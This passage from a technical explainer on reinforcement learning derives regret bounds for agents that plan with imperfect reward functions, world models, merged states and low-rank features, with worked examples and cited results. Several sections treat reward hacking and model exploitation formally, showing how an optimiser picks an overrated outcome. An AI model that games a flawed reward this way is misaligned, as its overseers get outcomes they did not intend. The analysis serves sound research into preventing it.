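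If the highest and lowest values in the model differ by only 2, misplacing 1% of the probability changes the expected next value by at most 0.02. With γ = 0.99, regret is then at most about 4, whereas doubling the tight limit in the table gives 99.5. The one-step comparison also accounts for reward and transition errors that cancel, for example when the model overstates an action's reward but predicts a next state whose value is too low.

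### Why a small average error is not enough

All these limits depend on the largest reward error. People who train a reward function on data usually know only its average error on a test set, and that average can be tiny even when the regret is large.

Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 outcomes. The approximate reward is correct for 999 of them, and the best of these has a true reward of 0.5. The last outcome has a true reward of −1 but an approximate reward of +1. The agent chooses this outcome and receives −1 instead of 0.5, so its regret is 1.5.

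The only error is 2, so the mean error is 2/1,000 = 0.002. A single choice has an effective horizon of 1. Using the mean error as ε would give a regret limit of 0.004, but the actual regret is 375 times that. Using the largest error gives a valid limit of 4.

If the agent had a million outcomes to choose from and the approximation were still wrong about only one, the mean error would fall to 0.000002, but the regret would still be 1.5. An agent that optimises the approximate reward picks the bad outcome every time, whereas one that chose at random would almost never pick it.

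The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the approximation scored the bad outcome −3 instead of +1, the mean error would be the same, but the agent would lose nothing. Underrating a single outcome causes a loss only if that outcome is the best one, and the loss is then only the difference between the best and second-best outcomes. If the approximation overrates a bad outcome, the agent can lose the full difference between that outcome and the best one.

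*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this weakness in learned rewards that depend on many variables, where an agent may be able to exploit an abnormally high value along a single dimension. Such an error is also more likely when there are more outcomes to choose from. If each outcome independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a badly inflated score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 outcomes has such a score. With 10,000 outcomes, it is almost certain.

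Some averages do limit regret. In the proof of the bound, each error counts in proportion to how often a policy meets it. If a is the average size of the error along the best policy's path and b is the average along the misled policy's path, with later steps discounted as usual, then

regret ≤ (a + b)/(1 − γ)

In the example with 1,000 outcomes, a is 0 and b is 2, so the limit is 2. But nobody knows the misled policy's path until the optimisation has produced that policy.

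Test data from before the optimisation can still help if they include enough of the states and actions that the misled policy meets. If no state-action pair occurs more than C times as often under that policy as in the test data, the policy's average error b is at most C times the average error on the test data. In the example, the agent always chooses an outcome that makes up 1/1,000 of an evenly spread test set, so C is 1,000 and b is at most 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, which is its actual value. A low average error on the test data is reassuring only if C is also small.

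### Separate limits for reward and transition error

Total variation distance is a poor measure when states are positions and speeds. If a robot's model predicts a position one millimetre from the true one, it has put all the probability on the wrong state, so δ is 1, the same as if the prediction were on the other side of the room.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) measures the transition error by distance instead. The paper studies agents that train entirely on event sequences generated by a learned model and scored by a learned reward. Its result extends earlier work by Asadi and colleagues, who assumed that the agent knows the true reward.

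The result requires the next state to follow with certainty from the current state and action. It also requires small changes in the inputs to have limited effects, which one expresses through Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be these constants for the transitions, the reward and the policy, and let d be the largest distance between the true and predicted next states. If γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, the error in a policy's return is at most

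ε/(1 − γ) + d × γL_r(1 + L_π)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The coefficient of the reward error is again the effective horizon. The coefficient of the transition error depends on how strongly the environment and the policy react to small differences. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the reward coefficient is 10 regardless of the policy. The transition coefficient is about 16 if the policy takes the same action everywhere (L_π = 0) and 180 if its action changes as much as the state does (L_π = 1).

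The condition on γL_f(1 + L_π) is restrictive because it requires a small deviation from the true path to shrink at each step, after discounting. If the environment can keep nearby states equally far apart, L_f is 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below about 0.01, so the policy must almost ignore the state. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

The researchers checked the inequality on 525 configurations, each made up of an environment, a policy and a perturbed model. In 150 synthetic cases, all the assumptions held by construction. The other 375 were linear–quadratic–Gaussian problems, which are standard control problems where the state changes linearly and the reward is quadratic. A quadratic reward has a Lipschitz constant only within a bounded region, so they kept the runs inside one. The transitions were deterministic in both groups.

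The inequality held in every configuration. At the median of the pooled results, the limit was about 65 times the actual error in the return. The median ratio was about 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic cases. In both groups, though, the worst case reached more than 99.8% of the limit. The error was below 1% of the limit in roughly two-thirds of the synthetic cases and above 50% in the rest. Dividing the limit by 65 to estimate the error would therefore have given a badly wrong answer in many of these cases. The check also concerned fixed policies and did not measure regret, which depends on the policy the agent chooses after optimising in the model.

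Timor and colleagues also tested how quickly the two errors fall with more data. In a synthetic control task, they trained neural networks to predict the reward and the next state, then measured the mean squared errors on separate test data. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 9 but the transition error by a factor of only 1.3. This suggests that the reward is easier to learn, probably because it is a single number while the next state is a long list of numbers. But these are average errors, which the researchers use as practical substitutes for the largest errors in their theorem. The example with 1,000 outcomes shows how much the two can differ.

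The formula also gives an optimal ratio of transition data to reward data for a fixed budget. In 30 control problems, it overestimated this ratio by a median factor of about 2,000. In a separate set of nonlinear test cases, replacing the worst-case Lipschitz constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each error gave a median error of about 5%. The formula seems to describe correctly how transition and reward errors trade off, but the worst-case constants make it useless for dividing a budget.

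REINFORCE is a training method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. If each reward reading contains independent noise that averages to zero, the expected policy update stays the same, and averaging over more runs reduces the extra variation. An error in the reward function itself generally pushes the update in a consistent direction, and more runs don't remove it. The approximate rewards of compressed models contain this second kind of error.

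### Reversed rankings

Regret depends only on the agent's final policy. During training, the agent passes through many policies, and each change that raises the approximate return may raise or lower the true return.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking by comparing how two reward functions rank policies. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π has a strictly higher return than π′ under the first reward and a strictly lower return under the second. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher approximate return never lowers the true return.

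The two-state example is hackable, since staying is better under the true reward and moving is better under the approximate one. But two rewards can meet the definition even if they have the same optimal policy. If three policies have true returns of 3, 2 and 1 and approximate returns of 3, 1 and 2, an agent that fully optimises the approximate reward has no regret. The rewards are still hackable because they rank the second and third policies differently.

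Unhackable rewards don't guarantee zero regret either. If the approximate returns are 3, 3 and 1, no pair of policies is reversed, but the agent may choose the second policy and lose 1 unit of true return.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in the same way for transitions. With the reward fixed, a model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has a strictly higher return under the true transitions and the other has a strictly higher return under the modelled ones. The paper proves a theorem that covers both kinds of reversal.

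The theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set. A stochastic policy is a list of action probabilities. A set of such policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to its probabilities gives another policy in the set. An example is the set of all policies that give every action a positive probability.

The gradient of the return at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the return fastest. A small change raises the return if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient, and lowers it if the angle is more than 90 degrees. If the gradients of the true and approximate returns point in different directions, some change makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with one and more than 90 degrees with the other. Shifting the policy slightly along this change, and slightly the opposite way, gives two new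 policies. One has the higher true return and the other has the higher approximate return, so their order is reversed.

A reversal is avoidable only if the gradients point in the same direction wherever neither is zero. In that case, the paper proves that the two returns put all policies in the same order, even outside the open set. The proof uses the fact that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Such functions are rigid, in the sense that a relation between them that holds throughout a small open region holds everywhere. It follows that on any set of policies containing an open set, one of three things is true:

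- The true and approximate returns rank all policies identically.
- At least one of them is the same for every policy.
- Some pair of policies is reversed.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved this for rewards, using the fact that return is linear in the visit counts. Their proof doesn't apply to transitions, because changing the transitions also changes the visit counts.

The theorem still applies when we consider only the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best return, or only policies that choose one action almost all the time. But if both policies in a reversed pair are within 0.1 of the best true return, choosing the wrong one lowers the true return by at most 0.1.

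The theorem also doesn't establish how common reversals are. For two rewards with the same transitions, the angle that Karwowski and colleagues use to compare them gives an estimate. If the angle is 1 degree and a change in the visit frequencies is equally likely to point in any available direction, the change has a 1 in 180 chance of raising one return and lowering the other. Reversals exist at any angle above zero, but few random changes produce one when the angle is small. An agent that optimises the approximate reward doesn't make random changes, so it may produce reversals more or less often than this.

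### Finite sets of policies

An agent may choose from a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. A finite list contains no open set, so the gradient argument doesn't apply.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable approximation of the true reward that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes between some of them. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses the whole ranking, and stopping as soon as two policies with different true returns have equal returns under the changed reward. At this point, the approximation has lost a distinction but has not yet reversed any.

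*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the returns become equal at the same moment, and the reward no longer distinguishes any policies. The two-state example has only two deterministic policies, so their visit counts always lie on a line. Any reward that distinguishes the two policies either ranks them correctly or reverses their order.

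No such theorem holds for transitions. The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions, and in each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so only in the first state. With γ = 0.9, the first policy returns 10 and the second returns 0, whatever the transitions are. The third returns between 0.5 and 9.5. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so none can make two of them tie or reverse their order.

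This case is harmless, because a planner would rank the three policies correctly with any model. It rules out a general guarantee like the one for rewards, but it doesn't show that finite lists usually lead to exploitation. The conditions under which a finite list allows a different but unexploitable model are an open question. The paper suggests there may be no simple answer, because returns depend nonlinearly on transitions.

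*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the general definition as particularly strict and applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the current learned reward. If the second policy has a strictly higher learned return than the reference policy, its true return must be at least as high as the reference policy's. This is much easier to satisfy than a condition on all policies, and closer to what a user of the agent would want to know.

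### A safe planning horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a tolerance, so that small reversals don't count. Call the tolerance τ. A reversal exceeds it if π is better than π′ by more than τ under the true transitions, and π′ is better than π by more than τ under the modelled ones. For rewards between 0 and 1, the longest effective horizon at which no such reversal can occur is

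H(τ, δ) = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)]/2

With a tolerance of 1 and a transition error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. This corresponds to a discount of about 0.91.

The formula comes from the tight simulation lemma. With an effective horizon of h and no reward error, the return of any policy is wrong by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal that exceeds the tolerance τ changes the difference between two policies' returns by more than 2τ. If the error in each return is at most B, the difference can change by at most 2B, so such a reversal is impossible when B ≤ τ. At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which equals the tolerance.

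The following example proves that the formula can't be improved in general. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state until it slips into a bad state, where it earns nothing forever. In the true environment, action A never slips and action B slips with probability δ. The model swaps these probabilities. With an effective horizon of 11 and δ = 0.01, A returns 11 and B returns 10 in the true environment, while A returns 10 and B returns 11 in the model. Each action is therefore better by exactly 1 in one of the two, and with any longer horizon this gap would exceed the tolerance.

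A simpler rule is that reversals stay within the tolerance τ if the effective horizon is below √(τ/δ), which is 10 steps here. Planning ten times as far at the same tolerance therefore requires a transition error δ about a hundred times smaller. By the exact formula, an effective horizon of 100 with a tolerance of 1 requires a δ of about 0.0001.

The same argument allows a longer horizon when only the reward is wrong. Each return is then wrong by at most εh, so no reversal exceeds the tolerance if h ≤ τ/ε. With a tolerance of 1 and a reward error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 100 steps instead of 11.

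An agent can stay within the safe horizon by using a lower discount factor, but it then gives less weight to real rewards further in the future. The formula doesn't include this loss. According to the paper, its result agrees with a 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that an agent with little data should plan with a shorter horizon.

The paper also compares the limit with actual reversals in a three-state MDP with γ = 0.9, using policies that have the same action probabilities in every state. The two exploitable models came from a search through random transitions.

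| Modelled transitions | Transition error δ | Largest actual reversal | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same return for every policy | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Same ranking as the true transitions | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| First exploitable model | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Second exploitable model | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The second exploitable model has a smaller transition error than the first, but its reversal is more than six times as large. The size of the error sets an upper limit on the damage but poorly predicts how much damage a particular model will cause.

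The paper acknowledges that its basic definition is restrictive and that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a serious safety problem in practice. The tolerance τ only partly addresses this because it doesn't directly measure regret. A reversal counts only if both differences exceed τ, so a policy that is much worse in the true environment passes the test if its return in the model is only slightly higher. In the two-state example, staying is better by 1 under the true reward, but moving is better by 0.2 under the approximate reward. No reversal exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, yet the agent loses 1. The stronger condition B ≤ τ limits regret to 2τ. In the worked example, an agent that plans within 11 steps can therefore lose at most 2 out of a maximum possible return of 11.

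## Merged states

The bounds so far compare two MDPs with the same states. Merging states can make a model's rewards and transitions wrong even when they are estimated from perfect data. It can also shrink the action gaps, so a smaller reward error can change the optimal policy.

A block's rewards and transitions are usually weighted averages over the states in the block, with weights that add up to 1. The regret bounds in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* hold for any such weights.

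### Criteria for merging

Merging states into blocks is exact when the states in each block have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each block. This condition is called stochastic bisimulation. Ortner proves in *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* that, under this condition, some optimal policy takes the same action throughout each block, so the merged model loses nothing. The proof covers policies judged by their average reward per step and assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy.

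States rarely match exactly, so in practice one allows a tolerance ε. There are two main criteria:

- Under approximate bisimulation, the rewards of merged states differ by at most ε, and so do their probabilities of leading to each block.
- Under the other criterion, the optimal value of each action differs by at most ε between merged states. Their rewards and transitions may be very different.

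The second criterion is close to value equivalence, which judges a model only by the values it predicts. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an environment with N states, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* proves these bounds:

| Merged states have similar | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³ |
| optimal action values | 2ε/(1 − γ)² |

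The proof of the second bound has three steps. Averaging values that differ by at most ε introduces an error of at most ε, and over the effective horizon these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the merged model's action values. If two action values are each wrong by that much, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can make this mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

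The first bound contains N because the probability of reaching each destination can be wrong by ε, and these errors add up over all destinations. With γ = 0.9 and 100 states, the first bound is below the maximum possible return of 10 only if ε is below about 0.00006, and the second only if ε is below 0.05. These thresholds are not fully comparable, because the first ε limits errors in rewards and probabilities, while the second limits errors in values, which can be as large as 10.

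*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) improves the first bound by replacing the number of original states with the number of blocks. It also proves that merging similar states can make the wrong action look best even when the model has no other error. In its three-state example, two states within the tolerance are merged, and the model's optimal action has a true value of 0, while another action is worth ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 1.

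If merged states must have similar action values, their best actions can differ only when the action gaps are small. Suppose left is better in one state and right in the other. Each action's value differs by at most ε between the two states, so the two action gaps add up to at most 2ε. But checking this criterion requires the optimal action values, and an agent that had them would not need the model. Rewards and transitions are easier to estimate in advance.

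Neither criterion always determines which states to merge. Ortner gives a case where the first state is similar to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are too different to merge. The second state can be merged with either of the others, and the two choices give different models.

Ortner also bounds the loss in average reward per step when future rewards are not discounted. Suppose that, for every action, the difference in reward between merged states plus the sum of the differences in their transition probabilities is below ε. The loss is then less than 2κε per step, where κ is a mixing time, roughly the number of steps an agent needs to reach a typical state. If κ = 50 and ε = 0.001, the agent loses less than 0.1 per step.

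### Two states that need opposite actions

Suppose that in state x, going left leads to G, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and going right leads to D, which gives 0 forever. In state y, left leads to D and right leads to G. The first step gives no reward in either state, and γ = 0.9. G has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so in both states the correct action has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, the wrong one has a value of 0, and the action gap is 9.

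Neither criterion allows merging x and y at a small tolerance, because some of their transition probabilities differ by 1 and their action values differ by 9. An agent may still merge them if its sensors can't distinguish them or if it compares only immediate rewards.

If x has a weight of 0.51 and y has a weight of 0.49, the actions have these values in the merged model:

- left: 0.9 × 0.51 × 10 = 4.59
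- right: 0.9 × 0.49 × 10 = 4.41

Left is still better, but only by 0.18. The two gaps of 9 point in opposite directions, so averaging nearly cancels them.

Suppose the approximate reward for the first step is 0.1 too low for left and 0.1 too high for right. The merged values become 4.49 for left and 4.51 for right, so the agent goes right. In the full model, the same error would leave gaps of 8.8 in x and 9.2 in y, so the policy would stay the same. Reversing the choice in x would take errors of more than 4.5 in the full model but only 0.09 in the merged one. Merging can therefore average large opposite gaps into a small one, so that a reward error too small to change the policy in the full model changes it in the merged one.

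An agent that is in x loses 9 by going right, although the merged model puts the loss at only 0.18. To separate the effect of merging from that of the reward error, one can compare the true returns from three models:

| Actual state | Full model | Merged model, correct reward (left) | Merged model, wrong reward (right) | Loss from merging | Further loss from the reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
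| x | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| x 51% of the time, y 49% | 9 | 4.59 | 4.41 | 4.41 | 0.18 |

If the weights match how often the agent is in each state, merging causes an average loss of 4.41. The reward error adds only 0.18, because the agent's gains in y nearly offset its losses in x. In this case, the merged model's figure of 0.18 is correct as an average. But the weights may have been chosen for a different environment. If the agent is actually always in x, merging alone causes no loss and the reward error causes a loss of 9.

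The weights themselves are just as delicate. Changing them to 0.49 and 0.51 would reverse the choice without any reward error.

### How fast the loss can grow

An agent that can still tell x from y can avoid the problem by merging only the values of states. It looks one step ahead from its actual state, using the true rewards and transitions, and uses the blocks' values only for what comes afterwards. In x it would compare G with D and go left. Such an agent loses no reward when x and y are merged, because both states have a value of 9.

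Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, analyses agents of this kind. Here ε is the smallest possible error when a single number per block has to represent the optimal values of all its states. If the weights are fixed in advance, regret is at most

4γε/(1 − γ)²

Van Roy proves with an example that no smaller bound holds in general. Expressed in rewards instead of costs, and with γ = 0.99, it has four kinds of state:

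- In state F, the reward is 0 forever.
- In state T, the agent can move to F for a reward of 0, or stay and pay 0.39.
- A very large number of other states give a reward of −0.002 once and then lead to F.
- Equally many states give a reward of +0.002 once and then lead to T.

In the full example, each step also has a tiny chance of a jump to a random state, so that every state remains reachable. The best policy is to move from T to F at once.

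F can be merged with the states that lead to it, and T with the states that lead to it. The true optimal values within each block differ by about 0.002, so one number per block can approximate them to within 0.001. But if all states have equal weights, F has little effect on its block's averages. The block's average reward is about −0.002, and its other states lead back into the same block. The merged model therefore repeats a one-time loss of 0.002 at every step, which makes the block worth about −0.2. For the same reason, the block that contains T seems to be worth about +0.2.

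Moving from T to F therefore appears to lose 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, so the agent stays and loses 0.39 instead. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it stays forever and loses 39 in total, compared with a bound of 39.6.

The total return a policy can achieve grows only like 1/(1 − γ), while the bound grows like γ/(1 − γ)². When the discount is close to 1, the policy from a merged model may therefore be no better than a random one, even if the blocks represent the optimal values well.

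This growth appears when the worst MDP is chosen separately for each discount. It doesn't continue indefinitely within one finite MDP. If γ rises to 0.999 in the example and the penalty stays at 0.39, the loss rises tenfold to 390, in line with the horizon, while the bound rises a hundredfold to almost 4,000. However, Van Roy proves that the ratio of the loss per step to ε has no upper limit across MDPs.

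Better weights can prevent most of the damage. If the weights match how often the resulting policy visits each state in the long run, regret averaged over those visits is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or about 0.2 in the example. An agent in the example spends nearly all its time in F or T, so the other states would get almost no weight and the false values of −0.2 and +0.2 would disappear.

The weights and the policy depend on each other, so consistent weights may not exist. Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them for a broad class of problems. Temporal-difference learning, which updates value estimates from the states an agent visits, is a similar approach. If a suitable version converges, a comparable bound applies to the result, but convergence is not guaranteed.

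### Planning for the worst weights

In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian attribute large losses to badly approximated values of suboptimal policies, a diagnosis they credit to Van Roy. The bound's ε measures only how well the blocks can represent the best policy's values, and in the example with F and T, that error is 0.001. But in the merged model, staying in T has a value of about +0.2, while its true value is −39, and the agent chooses the policy whose value the model overestimates most.

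Their remedy, robust approximation for aggregated MDPs (RAAM), makes the agent less likely to choose an action because of such an overestimate. For each action, the agent assumes the weights that give the lowest value. A parameter ω limits how far the weights can differ from chosen starting values. At ω = 0 the weights keep their starting values, as in ordinary merging, and at ω = 2 any weights are allowed.

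With ω = 2, the pessimistic return of a policy is never higher than its true return. Petrik and Subramanian use this to compare the policy that RAAM chooses with the best policy that treats all states in a block alike:

1. The chosen policy's true return is at least its pessimistic return.
2. Its pessimistic return is at least that of the best policy, because RAAM picks the policy with the highest pessimistic return.
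3. The best policy's pessimistic return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below its true return.

The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε now measures how closely one number per block can represent the values of that best policy. The bound no longer depends on the errors for other policies. In the example with F and T, the bound is 0.2 instead of 39.6. The pessimistic value is −39 for staying in T and about −0.2 for moving to F, so the agent moves.

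This bound leaves out part of the total loss. The best policy overall may do better than any policy that takes the same action throughout each block. Petrik and Subramanian point out that this difference doesn't depend on how one calculates the merged values. If the agent is in x 51% of the time and in y 49%, the difference is 4.41, and RAAM can't reduce it.

Full pessimism can make the choice between left and right more sensitive to reward errors. The worst case for left puts all the weight on y, and the worst case for right puts it all on x. Both actions then have a value of 0, so the remaining gap of 0.18 disappears and a reward error of any size can determine the policy.

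Petrik and Subramanian tested RAAM on an inverted pendulum task, in which the agent tries to keep a pole upright. They merged the states into a 40 × 40 grid and used a discount of 0.99. Ordinary merging and RAAM both solved the normal task reliably. They then added a reward for tilting the pole almost to the point of falling, which only a suboptimal policy could collect. As they raised this reward from 0 to 2, RAAM's return was more stable than ordinary merging's.

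The extra computation was small. One round of value updates took 8.8 milliseconds with ω = 2, compared with 8.7 for ordinary merging. Petrik and Subramanian acknowledge that not every problem will benefit, and they expect that people will have to tune ω and the starting weights in practice.

### The case for coarse models

Merging many states can still leave regret small. Merging often destroys the Markov property, because the next block may depend on which original state the agent was in. But *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) proves that if the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, regret is at most 4ε/(1 − γ)², whatever the weights and even if the merged process is not Markov. The result also covers models that merge actions, and environments where the whole history counts as the state.

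Majeed and Hutter use the example of a grid in which an agent looks for a target cell. The grid is nearly symmetric about a diagonal, so merging mirror-image cells roughly halves the number of states. They change a cell on one side so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. Because "up" then leads to a cell worth 3.01 instead of 3.74, they raise the reward for "up" by 0.73γ to compensate, and they lower the reward for "down" by the same amount. The cell's rewards and transitions no longer match those of its mirror image, so the two cannot be merged under approximate bisimulation with any small tolerance. However, the action values do not change, so merging the cells is still safe.

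The guarantee fails when the states match only in value. Both x and y have a value of 9, but any policy that always takes the same action in both gets 0 in one of them. Majeed and Hutter cite an earlier proof by Hutter that the loss in such cases can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that merged states share an optimal action if their values match exactly and the merged model's policy satisfies a further condition, which x and y violate.

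*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, makes a stronger argument for merging. It considers agents that train on small tasks and then face larger ones with situations that never occurred in training. A model with many abstract states can be more accurate, but the agent is less likely to have visited all of them. The paper assumes that every possible distribution of T training steps over K abstract states is equally likely, so the chance that an agent never visits a given abstract state is (K − 1)/(T + K − 1). For 1,000 steps, this is about 1% with 10 abstract states and 50% with 1,000.

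The total loss bound is therefore U-shaped, high for both very small and very large K. The paper illustrates this with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent moves on an infinite grid and learns after each move only whether it got closer to the goal. Its abstract state consists of its last few moves and observations. The researchers calculated a policy using starting points within three steps of the goal, then tested it from 50 steps away.

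A memory of four steps worked much better than a memory of one or two, because the shorter memories often left the direction of the goal unclear. Memories longer than four steps made performance worse, because the agent met sequences for which it had no stored action and had to choose at random. The researchers had enumerated all the sequences possible from the training positions, so more training from those positions would not have helped.

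In a second task, a sign at the start shows the agent whether the goal is to the left or the right. Three abstract states, one for each sign and one for the goal, are enough for perfect performance at any distance. An agent that remembers its entire history soon does no better than chance when it starts further from the goal than in training. The successful model merges a huge number of situations, but it keeps those that require going left separate from those that require going right. Merging x and y would remove this distinction.

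Like the earlier regret bound based on average errors, the paper's loss bound uses the errors along the paths of the optimal policy and the merged model's policy. It has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than the bound for approximate bisimulation and doesn't grow with the number of states. But the bound is small only if the errors are small along both policies' paths. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to walk left along an infinite chain to reach a reward. Merging the whole chain into a single state produces no error along the path of a policy that always walks right, because that path never reaches the reward.

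The paper leaves open how an agent could learn a suitable abstraction. Its experiments counted suboptimal actions in tasks with correct rewards, so they don't show whether the smaller models are more or less sensitive to reward errors.

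## Reduced-rank models and compressed rewards

A reduced-rank model keeps the states distinct, so x and y don't have to share an action. But a reward function can assign any number to each state and action, and a short list of features can't represent every such function, so the model drops any part of the reward that the features can't express.

### Rank and truncation

The transition probabilities under a fixed policy form a table with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The table's rank is the smallest number of basic rows whose weighted sums can produce every row. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, and every state leads to some mixture of the same three distributions over next states. The table has a million entries, but its rank is at most 3. Three basic rows and three weights per state, 6,000 numbers in total, reproduce it exactly.

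If no small number of rows is enough, one can truncate the table using its singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of rank-1 patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Truncation to rank k keeps the k strongest patterns. The total squared error of the truncated table is the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped patterns, and no other table of rank k has a smaller error.

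In *Low-rank Feature Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, Behzadian and Petrik use truncation to choose a model's features. With limited data, a model with many features is likely to fit noise, and a lower rank reduces this risk. They expect the method to work when the transition table has a good low-rank approximation, and warn that the policy may be bad otherwise.

One can also compress the successor measure, a table with a row for each starting state and action. Each row lists the expected discounted visits to every state-action pair under a given policy. As before, summing the rewards weighted by these visits gives the value of the starting action.

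Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, include a short proof that this table always has full rank, however low the rank of the transitions. If P is the table of transitions between state-action pairs and I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the successor measure is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

Multiplying a list of numbers by P replaces each number with a weighted average of the list, so the largest absolute value can't grow. Subtracting γ times these averages from the original list therefore leaves a largest absolute value of at least (1 − γ) times the original. Since γ < 1, I − γP turns only a list of zeros into a list of zeros, so it has an inverse, and that inverse has full rank.

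In one small example, an environment has 50 states with two actions each, and the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. The agent picks its actions by coin toss, and γ = 0.99. The transition table has rank 1 because all its rows are the same. In the successor measure, each row has 0.99 expected visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs, plus 1 for the pair where the agent starts. Its strongest pattern gives every pair the same value and has a strength of 100, while the other 99 patterns each have a strength of 1.

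Truncating the successor measure to rank 1 gives a table in which every entry is 1. The truncation keeps 99% of the sum of squared entries, but it gives both actions the same value in every state. The agent controls only the immediate reward in this environment, and the truncation removes that reward from the comparison between actions. Truncating the transitions to rank 1 and keeping the exact rewards would lose nothing.

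### Projecting the reward

A model with a short list of features φ(s, a) usually approximates the reward by a weighted sum of them. Least squares chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ ρ(s, a) × [R(s, a) − w · φ(s, a)]²

Here ρ(s, a) is the share of the data that comes from each state and action. The fitted reward, w · φ, is the projection of R onto the features. Call it R̂, and call the remainder e = R − R̂. If two policies have visits d and d′, the true difference between their returns is

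(d − d′) · R̂ + (d − d′) · e

The model contains only the first term. If the second term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The remainder has no effect on a policy's return if d/ρ, the ratio of the policy's visits to the data, is a weighted sum of the features. This is because least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with every feature over the data, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. A policy that goes mainly to places where the data are scarce is unlikely to satisfy this condition, because its ratio is very large there and small elsewhere.

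For a fixed policy, the Bellman error measures how far the model's values are from satisfying the Bellman equation in the true environment. Behzadian and Petrik write it as the sum of the reward remainder e and γ times an error from the compressed transitions. They tested their method on random problems with 100 states, random rewards and a transition table of rank 40. They report that the error fell to zero once the model had 40 features.

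Forty features are enough to remove the transition part of the error. Removing the reward part requires features that also reproduce the reward, and features taken from the transitions alone generally can't reproduce a reward made of 100 random numbers. The full version of the method adds the reward to the table as an extra column before truncating. Whether truncation keeps the reward then depends on the reward's scale. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can make the reward column small enough to be discarded.

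### Three options and one feature

Suppose an agent chooses once among options A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one feature, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. A and B each have a weight of 0.4995 in the data, and C has a weight of 0.001.

Least squares with one feature has a simple solution:

w = ΣρφR / Σρφ² = 2.4975/2.5225 = 0.990

The predicted rewards are therefore 0.99 for A, 1.98 for B and 4.95 for C. The fit misses only 1% of the weighted sum of squared rewards, but the agent picks C and gets 0 instead of 2. As in the earlier example with 1,000 outcomes, one error is large even though the average error is small.

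More data about C would reveal the bad fit but wouldn't correct the choice. With equal weights, w falls to 0.167 and the fit misses 83% of the sum of squares, but C still has the highest prediction. The model can never rank B first, because B's feature value lies between those of A and C. A positive w puts C first, and a negative w puts A first. Adding a constant to the predictions wouldn't help, because it shifts all three equally.

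A second feature, the square of the first, makes B a possible choice. The result then depends on the data:

| Features | Weight of C in the data | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Share of squares missed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.98 | 4.95 | 1.0% | C |
| One | 33.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 83% | C |
| Two | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.94 | 3.03 | 0.6% | C |
| Two | 33.3% | 1.23 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.5% | B |

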